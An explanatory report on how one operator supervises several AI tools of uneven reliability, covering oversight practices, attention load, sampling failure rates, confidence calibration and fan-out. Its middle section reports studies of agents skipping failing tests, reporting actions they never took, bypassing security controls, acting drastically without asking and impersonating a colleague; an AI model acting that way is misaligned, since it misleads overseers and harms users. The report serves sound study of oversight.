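# Supervising several AI tools of uneven reliability

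## What it means to supervise several AI tools at once

Supervising AI tools means giving them tasks, following what they do, checking what they produce and stepping in when something goes wrong. The operator is the person who does this work and is responsible for the results. A tool is any AI system that works for the operator. Some tools do one narrow job, such as summarizing a long document. Others, called agents, take many steps by themselves, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages, before they return a result. Supervision is hard because of brittle competence, which means that a tool does some tasks well but fails at others that look much the same. Good and bad work often look alike, and the operator has limited time to tell them apart.

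### Supervisory control

Engineers studied this arrangement, which they call supervisory control, long before there were AI agents. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to develop the idea. In his strict sense of the term, a person programs a computer from time to time and keeps receiving information from it, while the computer itself runs the control loop. It measures the state of the process, compares that with the goal and acts on the difference, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Under manual control, the person would work the levers and valves directly.

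Supervision has two common forms. In one, the machine runs continuously, and the person checks it now and then and changes its instructions if the results seem wrong. In the other, the machine carries out an instruction, reports back and waits for the next one.

The chapter *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* compares the machine to "a talented assistant". The person's main job is then to monitor it, because deciding whether to step in requires first estimating the system's state and whether it needs human skill at all. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. It adds that even with this list, the proper human role in a given setting is difficult to work out.

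*Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983), a chapter for the US National Research Council, describes jobs of this kind in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban transit, deep-sea robotics and the monitoring of hospital patients. Operators must absorb a lot of information quickly and draw complicated inferences from it, and their decisions can have serious consequences. Supervising AI tools is closely similar but not identical. A plant operator reads temperatures and pressures off instruments, while someone who supervises a document summariser gets a page of fluent text and often can check it only by going back to the original document.

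Take an invented case: an operator at a small company that sells workshop equipment online. The operator runs four tools.

- The coding agent changes and tests the software behind the company's website.
- The document summariser condenses supplier contracts and market reports for the managers.
- The email tool answers customers' questions about orders, returns and refunds.
- The invoice tool reads suppliers' invoices and enters the amounts into the accounts.

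The operator here uses both forms of supervisory control. The email tool and the invoice tool run all day and the operator checks on them from time to time, whereas the coding agent and the summariser do one job at a time and then stop. The tools' mistakes also take different amounts of time to discover. A wrong email reaches a customer within seconds. A wrong amount may stay in the accounts until a supplier complains, and if the summariser leaves out a clause in a contract, quite possibly nobody will ever notice.

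### Four kinds of oversight work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes what people actually do to oversee AI, while most writing on the subject describes what they ought to do. The three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, for about an hour each. All 17 used software agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The developers described four kinds of work.

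The earliest form of control consists of settings, prohibitions and standing instructions put in place before the operator hands over any task. One developer kept a list of things that the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file that explains the code base to the agent, and called that file the most important asset of all. Others kept the default settings. Several felt that they had little real control whatever they did, in one case because another team had set up the agent and probably chosen its model.

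Next, the developer and the agent draft a plan for a particular task, and the developer corrects it before the agent starts. Many developers also split a large task into small pieces that they could test separately, and one would write the few crucial lines by hand if the agent's plan kept missing the point. It is hard to know how much to spell out. One developer described asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. An agent that takes the request literally produces the fixed route X, T, Y, while a human programmer would see the need for a new setting for the length of the stop. An agent left to fill such gaps may also do so inconsistently. Another developer had learned not to go "completely hands-off", because an agent would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and a different one hours later.

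Monitoring during the run means watching the agent's log of actions or its written reasoning, and pausing it if it strays from the task. The developers rarely did this. Most never looked at the reasoning unprompted, and those who did only glanced at it. They relied on rough cues, such as a run that took unusually long. Correcting an agent midway often failed, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring was rare because the tasks were small, so developers lost little by waiting for the finished result. If so, monitoring this rarely may work poorly for agents that spend hours on one job.

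The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. They read the changed code, ran tests and sent faulty work back. How closely they looked depended on what was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. After each correction, they had to read the code again because the agent might have changed something else. To keep up, developers judged the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed. The researchers consider these shortcuts necessary because no one could examine all the output, but they leave open which ones are safe.

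The operator with four tools might do the same kinds of work by setting a rule that the email tool may not grant refunds above a certain sum, agreeing on an outline before the coding agent works on the payment page, checking the email queue mid-afternoon, and comparing the day's invoice entries with the originals.

The division into four is a convenience, as the researchers acknowledge. They asked about the time before, during and after a run, and those questions shaped the answers. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, although the five from other firms gave similar accounts. Still, the interviews show that much of supervision happens before the tool has done anything. An operator who thinks of the job as checking finished work could easily miss this.

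### The load at one company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has published a study of its own staff. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck for what the company's AI agents could produce. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour of human work. In the company's research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* in the Financial Express.

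Six hours of agent time per human hour does not mean six times the work. According to *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, in the Spanish-language outlet Diario TI, the researchers assumed that every person worked a 40-hour week. They calculated agent time by adding up the running time of each agent and any subagents it started, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. An agent that starts three subagents can therefore log several hours of agent time in one hour. If employees actually worked 60 hours a week, the ratio would be four to one.

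Agents in interactive Claude sessions also spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. That figure presumably includes time when the person was at lunch, in a meeting or asleep, so it probably overstates how long agents wait for somebody who is at the desk. An idle agent may also cost very little, and Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that the researchers never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

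The reading load is harder to dismiss. Hochstein relays the study's estimates of how long a staff member would need to read a week of agent output at 250 words a minute: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research. The finance estimate exceeds a 40-hour work week. The engineering and research output runs to roughly 6.4 million words, and reading it would take more than twice the 168 hours in a full week. Presumably much of that is intermediate output that nobody needs to read, but someone has to decide which parts those are, and checking output takes a good deal more work than reading it once.

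The agents don't help much with sorting out which requests are urgent. One engineer compared them to children who sound equally urgent whether they want a juice box opened or have a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this with an older argument from automation research that a machine needs some model of the people it works with, including what they are busy with, to interrupt them at the right moments.

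Managing the agents has become a job in itself. Wilmers and colleagues use the term "meta-work" for writing instructions, building tracking systems, coordinating agents and reviewing their results. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. These are shares of sessions, so they give only a rough idea of the hours involved. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) takes its title from one employee's description of how the job now felt.

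All of this comes from a single company that builds and sells the agents and pushes its staff to use them. The researchers say it does not represent most firms, and the ratios would probably be lower almost anywhere else today. The arithmetic behind them still applies more widely. Agent hours can multiply without giving the operator more hours in the day, which puts some limit on how many tools one person can supervise.

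### How supervision fails

An operator who cannot read everything has to rely on the tools to some degree. One recognized mistake is complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. For example, an operator who finds no errors for three weeks might stop comparing the invoice tool's entries with the invoices, although the tool still gets some wrong. Light checking is correct when a tool almost never fails at a task and its failures do little harm, so nobody can tell whether light checking is complacent without knowing how often the tool fails.

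Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine produces over other evidence, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning of it. For example, an operator might approve a summary that gives a contract's end date as June, despite remembering December. Dhanorkar and colleagues saw signs of this bias among the developers they studied, mainly when the work was unfamiliar. One developer said that when an agent used a software library they had never worked with, they usually had no choice but to trust the agent. Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month before, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit". That developer checked the code conscientiously but didn't know enough about the language for the check to be worth much.

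A miss is an error that a check lets through, and a false alarm is a warning about sound work. If an automatic filter on the email tool raises no warning about a reply granting a refund the company does not owe, and the reply goes out, that is a miss. Holding back a correct reply because it contains the word "lawyer" is a false alarm. The terms also apply to human checkers, so an operator who skims past a wrong total has made a miss. Making a filter stricter usually reduces misses but adds false alarms, each of which takes some of the operator's time.

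The failures described so far occur while the operator is watching, but problems also arise when the operator has to take over. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator that the designers hoped to remove. The designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is tiring observation and the handling of abnormal conditions. The operator also loses the routine work that kept their skills in practice. When the automation fails, the operator must step in at the most difficult moment with skills that have gone unused, and so needs more training than before.

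Bainbridge had industrial plants in mind, where trouble may call for action within minutes. Operators of AI tools are often under less pressure, since a wrong invoice entry can usually wait until tomorrow. But they lose practice too. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed wanted to make a very small change to agent-written code, something like a font size, and spent quite a while just understanding the code, "because I didn't write it".

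Newcomers may never acquire the skill at all. The share of junior people among Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9% as the company came to rely on agents, although its total technical hiring kept growing. Hochstein expects that if the whole industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of senior engineers. Anthropic still does not trust its agents to replace senior engineers' judgement.

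## Finding out where each tool fails

Because of brittle competence, the operator needs a separate failure rate for each tool on each task class. A task class is a group of similar tasks on which the tool fails at roughly the same rate.

The operator with four tools has five task classes, because the invoice tool is much less reliable on foreign-currency invoices than on ordinary ones. The invented figures below count only silent failures, which are wrong results that look finished and trigger no error message or failed test. The catch rate is the share of a tool's errors that the operator finds when checking. The operator can measure it by planting known errors.

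| Task class | Items a day | Failure rate | Cost of an uncaught failure (dollars) | Catch rate | Minutes per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 20 | 10% | 200 | 70% | 15 |
| Summaries | 60 | 5% | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| Customer emails | 100 | 2% | 100 | 90% | 1 |
| Standard invoices | 36 | 0.5% | 300 | 90% | 3 |
| Foreign-currency invoices | 4 | 15% | 300 | 90% | 3 |

On an average day the invoice tool makes 0.18 errors on the 36 standard invoices and 0.6 errors on the four foreign ones. That is 0.78 errors in 40 invoices, or 1.95%, which is close to the email tool's 2%. But the error rate is 0.5% for standard invoices and 15% for foreign ones, so the foreign invoices produce about 77% of the errors even though they make up only a tenth of the volume.

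The average can also change when the tool has not. If the company took on more overseas suppliers and received 12 foreign invoices a day instead of four, the tool's average failure rate would rise to about 4.1%. An operator who tracked only the average might conclude that the tool had become less reliable.

### The jagged frontier

In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a well-known experiment on AI's uneven abilities with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They coined the phrase "jagged technological frontier" for the boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly. The boundary is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

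Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tested each consultant's starting performance, then randomly assigned the consultants to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One task was to develop and market a new product, which required ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. The other was a brand strategy case in which the consultants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes.

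GPT-4 greatly helped consultants with the product assignment. Those who used it completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher. But it made consultants less accurate on the brand strategy case, where 84.5% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the key point, which was harder to find in the interviews, and the consultants tended to accept its wrong conclusion.

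The study used a single case to represent all tasks outside the frontier, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to other tasks. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and newer models may well solve that case. The result is still useful because the participants were experienced and the work was familiar, yet nothing in GPT-4's answer showed them which side of the frontier they were on. A little training in prompting did not help them tell either.

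Newer models are still uneven. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of hospital records. One audit asks whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the patient's normal creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) and the time of the scan, follow the later readings and apply the clinical standard. On the half of the cases used for development, the systems reached the right verdict 65.9% to 75.7% of the time. Several of them ran inside Claude Code and Codex, which programmers use to build real software.

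Some of this unevenness probably comes from training. A program can mark a maths answer or run the tests on a piece of code, so a developer can set a model huge numbers of such exercises and reward the correct results. Marking a contract summary takes a person, or another model that may itself be wrong. Models are therefore likely to be stronger, and to improve faster, where a program can check the answer. This is a problem for the operator, because failures in open-ended work also tend to be silent. Checkable work can still contain errors, since tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and the coding agent's 10% consists entirely of changes that passed them.

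### Why impressions mislead

Most people judge a tool by trying it on a few things and extrapolating. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people extrapolate. Survey respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard collections of AI tests.

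For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, they were often wrong. In one pair, Llama-2 (70B) correctly tracked a football player through a series of position swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it failed. In another pair, it answered an economics question correctly but got basic arithmetic wrong.

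Errors of this kind can make a better tool produce worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may give it all their mathematics, including the single-variable problems it can't do, while a user of the first model sticks to arithmetic and gets no errors.

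They also compared eight real models with the expectations people would form of them. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569. For a cautious user who hands over a question only when at least 99% sure the answer will be correct, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, behind the much smaller Alpaca with 0.392. This is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more, because the gap is small, GPT-4 still led at a threshold of 90%, and the expectations came from a statistical model fitted to the survey, not from people who had used these systems.

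The simpler finding that people extrapolate badly is better supported, because other experiments had similar results. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), participants predicted ChatGPT's performance on maths problems from how hard the problems are for humans, even though the two were uncorrelated. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence to the contrary. People also project their own preferences onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), He, Shorrer and Xia asked people to predict the economic choices an AI would make for a user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what the participants chose themselves than to what the AI chose. An operator might similarly assume that the email tool would be generous to the same customers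 they would.

In a later experiment, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) gave 240 people a simulated AI with accuracy fixed at 30% for finding grammar errors, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten rounds of each task, saw the correct answer after every round and then estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. Someone whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next task with an estimate three to four points higher.

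The researchers treat any carry-over between tasks as an error, which seems too strict. Participants knew they were dealing with one system, and skill at one task is some evidence of skill at another. The slow learning within each task is harder to defend. Participants moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as probability theory required, even though they saw the correct answer every time. Operators seldom see the correct answer, so a few weeks of casual use will probably teach them less.

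### Grading a sample

The operator can count a tool's failures instead of relying on an impression. The operator sorts the work into task classes, takes a random sample from each, grades it carefully and estimates the failure rate from the results.

Sensible classes are based on features the operator can recognise before seeing the result, such as the currency of an invoice, the length of a contract or the part of the website that a code change touches. The initial sorting is a guess, and the operator can improve it after seeing where the errors fall. An operator who notices that most of the bad invoices in a sample were foreign, and makes foreign invoices a class for that reason, will tend to overestimate that class's failure rate if they calculate it from the same sample. A fresh sample avoids this bias. Chatrath and colleagues guard against the same problem by making all their choices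 on half of the cases and testing them on the other half.

Sampling each class separately is important. If the operator picks 60 invoices at random from the whole pile, only about six will be foreign, and there is a 31% chance that none of the 60 contains an error. The operator could easily conclude that the invoice tool is fine. If all 60 were foreign, with a failure rate of 15%, the chance of finding no errors would be less than one in 10,000.

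The items should also be reasonably independent. The operator learns less from 20 invoices with the same layout from the same supplier than from 20 invoices from different suppliers, and running the tool five times on one invoice still tests only one case.

Grading has to be more thorough than everyday checking. The operator's ordinary check of a summary finds 80% of the errors, so a grader who checked no more carefully would measure a true failure rate of 5% as 4%. A good way to grade an invoice entry is to read the amount off the original before looking at what the tool entered. The operator should also decide before grading what counts as success. An email that grants the correct refund but mentions another customer's order should count as a failure, but a grader who looks only at the refund would pass it.

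For each item, the grader records whether the work was sound, failed visibly or failed silently. After a visible failure, someone has to spend time redoing the work, but a silent failure can go unnoticed and cause damage. For example, the coding agent might fail on 15 of 60 sample tasks, 12 of them visibly. If it again fails on 15 after an update, with 12 of the failures now silent, its success rate is the same but it is far more dangerous to leave unsupervised.

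### What a sample can show

Suppose that the operator grades 60 items from one class and finds no failures. The true failure rate might still be above zero. If it is *p*, each item has a chance of 1 − *p* of being sound, and the chance that all 60 are sound is (1 − *p*)^60. To get an upper bound at 95% confidence, the operator finds the rate at which a perfect sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

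(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

A sample of 60 items with no failures rules out failure rates above about 5%, at 95% confidence. With no failures in *n* items, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, which here is 3/60.

A bound of 5% is enough to show that a class is far more reliable than the foreign-currency invoices, but not that it is as reliable as the standard ones. To put the bound at 0.5%, the operator would have to grade about 600 invoices without finding an error, which would take 30 hours even at the three minutes an ordinary check takes. A tool whose true failure rate was exactly 0.5% would pass this test only one time in 20. A person working alone can therefore find the bad classes by grading, but can rarely prove that a good class is very good.

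When the sample does contain failures, the exact calculation is called Clopper–Pearson, and statistics programs do it automatically. Chatrath and colleagues use it for the audits that their systems complete without human review. If three of a week's 20 foreign invoices are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 15%, but the 90% interval runs from about 4% to 34%. The operator would need three weeks to collect 60 such invoices. Until then, the 15% in the table is a rough figure, and any calculation that depends on it is worth repeating with 5% and with 30%.

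Results also go out of date. Chatrath and colleagues classify changes by how much of the work has to be redone. If only the cost of a failure or the required reliability changes, the old grades still hold and the operator only needs to recalculate. If the definition of success changes, the operator can regrade stored results, provided the records contain what the new definition needs. If the model, its instructions, its software or the mix of work changes materially, the operator has to run the tool on the tasks again. Keeping a set of old tasks with known answers makes this much quicker after a model update, although the operator should add some recent tasks because the work changes too.

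### Failures in how the work was done

A tool can deliver a correct result and still have done something it shouldn't have. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, compiled a list of such failures from 163,487 posts on eight Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find posts describing an agent that handled a job in an unexpected way, and checked a sample of the model's decisions by hand. They sorted the 6,623 failures they found into 23 categories and seven groups.

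| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | The agent runs on long after it has stopped making progress |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | The agent departs from a plan that the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reports an action that it never took |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | The agent takes a drastic step without asking |
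| Social norm violation | 6.8% | The agent presents a wrong answer with great confidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names to a stranger |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | The agent gets past failing tests by skipping them |

These percentages are shares of complaints, so they do not tell an operator how often each problem will occur. The forums are mostly about programming, and people post about what annoyed them. The researchers also left out cases in which an agent was unable to do the task, which a failure rate would include. The list is more useful as a checklist for grading.

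Memory is a poor substitute for such a list. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of this kind, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 categories. When the researchers showed people written scenarios, at least one person reported having experienced each category. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

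The participants also rated the categories they considered most serious as the hardest to notice. Only five of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, and only one of 14 had seen an agent expose information. These low counts are not very reassuring, because people cannot report a failure they never noticed.

An agent's log often contains the evidence of a silent failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

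The researchers had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The original error typically came about 18% of the way through the run, so when the operator finds a bad result, reading the log from the beginning can help show what kind of task or input caused the error. That may well suggest a new task class. We can't tell from this study whether an alarm for such contradictions would be practical, because the researchers examined only failed runs, and successful ones may contain plenty of contradictions too.

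### When a tool's stated confidence helps

Many tools can attach a confidence figure to their results. If the figure is lower when the tool is wrong, the operator can accept the confident results and review the rest. The deployed reliability is then

(share accepted × accuracy of accepted work) + (share reviewed × success rate of review).

Two tools with nearly equal average accuracy can therefore need different amounts of human work. In tests by Chatrath and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict on 72.8% of the development cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. The researchers used those cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, then tested it on 375 new ones. Both systems met a reliability target of 76%, but GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of the audits, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5.

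The difference came from the confidence figures. The formula implies that the verdicts accepted without review were right about 84% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5 was better at giving low confidence to its wrong verdicts. Across all 16 systems, this ability had almost no correlation with accuracy, so a leaderboard of accuracy scores would not help an operator find systems that have it.

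No clinician reviewed the audits in this experiment. The researchers assumed that human review would succeed 90% of the time, and the result depends on that assumption. At the chosen thresholds, GPT-5.4 would miss the target if reviewers succeeded less than about 80% of the time, while Sonnet 5 would still meet it at 68%. The share of audits sent for review also changes in large steps when a system uses only a few confidence values, because it then has only a few possible thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus had better confidence figures than MiniMax-M3 and the same accuracy, yet it needed nearly twice as much review because its nearest available threshold overshot the target. The ranking of Sonnet 5 above GPT-5.4 still seems sound, since Sonnet 5 needed less review and had higher estimated reliability.

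Some confidence figures are nearly useless. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence values, and it could qualify only if every case went to a human. The Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases.

An operator can run a crude version of this test by sorting a sample of graded work by stated confidence and comparing the failures in the upper and lower halves. Small samples can easily mislead. If 60 code changes contain six failures, at least five would fall in the less confident half about one time in ten even if the confidence figures were meaningless. The operator also has to test each task class separately. A tool that gave low confidence to all foreign invoices and high confidence to all standard ones would look useful across the whole pile without showing which foreign invoices are wrong.

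### Tools that share a model

Different products often run on the same underlying model. If all four of the operator's tools do, a weakness in the model can appear in several of them. A model that reads 03/04 as 4 March when the writer meant 3 April could enter the wrong due date for an invoice, misstate a deadline in a contract summary and give a customer the wrong delivery date. When the operator finds an error like that in one tool, it makes sense to check the others for it.

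A second opinion is also worth less when both tools use the same model. Suppose the operator has another tool read the foreign invoices, and it also gets 15% of them wrong. If the two tools' errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 2.25% of the invoices. If both tools fail on the same invoices, the figure stays at 15%, and if they also make the same mistake, their agreement will make the wrong amount look well supported. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, and the operator can estimate it from a graded sample. If each tool gets nine of 60 invoices wrong, both should fail on only one or two if their errors are independent, while seven shared failures would point to a common weakness.

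Tools can also fail together because of something outside the model, such as an outage or an update at the provider. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs by one team of agents and found that in 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had shut down the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that none of the agents had written. An operator who saw only that answer would have had no reason to suspect a crash. After a provider's update, the operator should regrade every tool that depends on that provider.

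Tools that share a model can fail at different rates, because their instructions, data and surrounding software also affect the results. The operator would still need to grade the invoice tool on dates, even though the email tool has a good record with them.

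## How many tools one person can supervise

An operator who knows where each tool fails can estimate how much attention it needs. The number of tools one person can supervise depends on how long each tool can work well by itself and how much of the operator's time it takes when it can't. Robotics researchers call this number fan-out. They had a simple formula for it by the early 2000s, but later studies mostly found the formula too optimistic.

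### The basic formula

The formula uses two measurements. Neglect time is how long a tool can work acceptably without the operator, and interaction time is how long the operator must spend on it each time it needs attention. Suppose a tool can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention. It takes up three minutes of every 15, or 20% of the operator's time, so five such tools would take up all of it.

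Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this fraction the robot attention demand and define fan-out as its inverse:

attention demand = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

In the example, fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5. While one tool works alone for 12 minutes, the operator has time to visit four others, and the added 1 counts the original tool.

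If the operator also needs two minutes at each visit to remember what the tool was doing, interaction time rises to five minutes and fan-out falls to 12/5 + 1 = 3.4, or three tools in practice. Olsen and Goodrich thought that regaining context was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots. It is harder when the robots differ, because the operator has to recall what each one can do as well as what it was doing. Switching from a code change to a supplier contract presumably takes more effort than switching between two code changes.

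Neglect time also depends on what quality of work the operator accepts. Someone who tolerates more errors can leave the same tool alone for longer and will calculate a higher fan-out. A fan-out figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what standard the operator applied.

A mixed set of tools can be too much for one operator even when their total demands fit the time available. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) point out in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to attend to the others. Suppose a coding agent can work alone for an hour and then needs a 15-minute review, while an email tool needs a one-minute check every ten minutes. Together they take less than a third of the operator's time. But the email tool can't wait 15 minutes, so the operator has to interrupt every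 code review or check the emails late.

### Waiting, lost track and misplaced trust

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle spends waiting for its operator. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones, which flew to their targets mostly by themselves. The operators replanned routes when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, armed and fired the weapons. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven replanning events and one with 13.

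A drone might wait because the operator was busy with another drone or because the operator had not noticed that it needed help. The first kind of wait averaged 35 seconds and the second averaged 264 seconds. The researchers counted a wait as the second kind only when the operator was not doing anything else. Not noticing accounted for 63% of total delay in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Both totals included the time operators spent solving the problems.

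Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting time into the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With the data from the busier session, this reduced predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the display gave. The 36% drop was for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. In the running example, an average wait of three minutes would reduce fan-out from 3.4 to 12/(5 + 3) + 1 = 2.5.

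The new formula counts waiting as if it used up the operator's time, even though the operator can help another tool in the meantime. The waiting time is better understood as a penalty for tools that stand idle or do poor work. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast. Only three people used each version of the display, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

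One of those differences involved a display that highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. It seems to have made things worse, because people kept adjusting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Operators of AI tools probably have even more trouble noticing problems, because a silent failure looks like finished work, while a drone that flies into danger shows up on the map.

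It is sometimes useful to make a tool wait. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026), a paper on robots that ask people questions, cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which interruptions in the middle of a computer task made people slower, more anxious and more prone to error than interruptions at natural breaks. The lesson applies to any tool that can send a notification. An operator halfway through a contract may do better to finish the page before responding to the email tool.

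Neglect time is also hard to measure. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first tried putting a simulated robot in a random place, giving it a goal and timing how long it made progress. The results were consistently too high because real users redirected robots early when they saw trouble coming, or did not trust them and gave them only short trips.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can run by itself from how long the operator thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common older models predicted more robots than people managed, and a new model based on this distinction came closer. The robot's real ability sets the upper limit on how many robots a person can manage, and people fall further below that limit as their estimate of the robot's ability becomes less accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of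 Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) found the same advantage for the new model in a different test setting.

The running example shows the harm in trusting tools for either too short or too long a time. Without the two minutes for regaining context, each tool can work for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention. An operator who trusts the tools for only six minutes can run 6/3 + 1 = 3 of them instead of five. An operator who trusts them for 24 minutes can visit nine, but each works acceptably for only 12 minutes of its 27-minute cycle. On average, four of the nine are working well, four are idle or producing bad work, and one has the operator's attention. Four would also be working well if the operator ran only five tools, so the four extra tools add no useful work.

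### Utilisation and queues

Utilisation is the share of the operator's time that the tools take up. In the basic formula it is 100%, because five tools each take up 20%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when utilisation was above about 70%.

Tools also finish at irregular times. Sometimes two need attention at once, and sometimes none does. Queueing theory has a standard model for this, which engineers use for mechanics who look after several machines. Suppose that the 12 minutes and the three minutes are averages, with many shorter times and a few much longer ones (an exponential distribution). The operator helps one tool at a time, and a tool that needs help stops until the operator gets to it. The model then gives these results:

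| Tools | Operator busy | Tools working, on average | Average wait for the operator (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 38% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 55% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 69% | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 80% | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 88% | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 97% | 3.9 | 9.8 |

Each extra tool adds less than the one before. Going from one tool to two raises the average number working at once by 0.7, but going from six to eight raises it by only about 0.35 in total. That average can't exceed four, however many tools the operator starts, because every 12 minutes of a tool's work needs three minutes of attention. An operator who wanted to be busy less than 70% of the time would stop at four tools. If the operator needed two more minutes per visit to recall what the tool was doing, three tools would already keep them busy 73% of the time.

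In *Reverse to Advance*, Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) timed a robot arm that practised jobs such as fitting a disk over a rod. The robot put the objects back after each attempt, and a person stepped in when that failed. On a test-tube task, the robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of running. Ten such robots would take up 30.8% of one person's time (10 × 42/1,365). The same calculation gives between 8.5% and 23.6% for the other three tasks. Requests for help can still overlap when the average load is this low.

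The researchers calculated these figures from one robot rather than by running ten at once, and they warn that an average doesn't limit how many robots need help at the same moment. If the ten robots on the test-tube task got into trouble independently, roughly one request in four would arrive while another robot already needed help. These overlaps matter little if the robot can pause, as these could, but much more if the tool is sending emails to customers.

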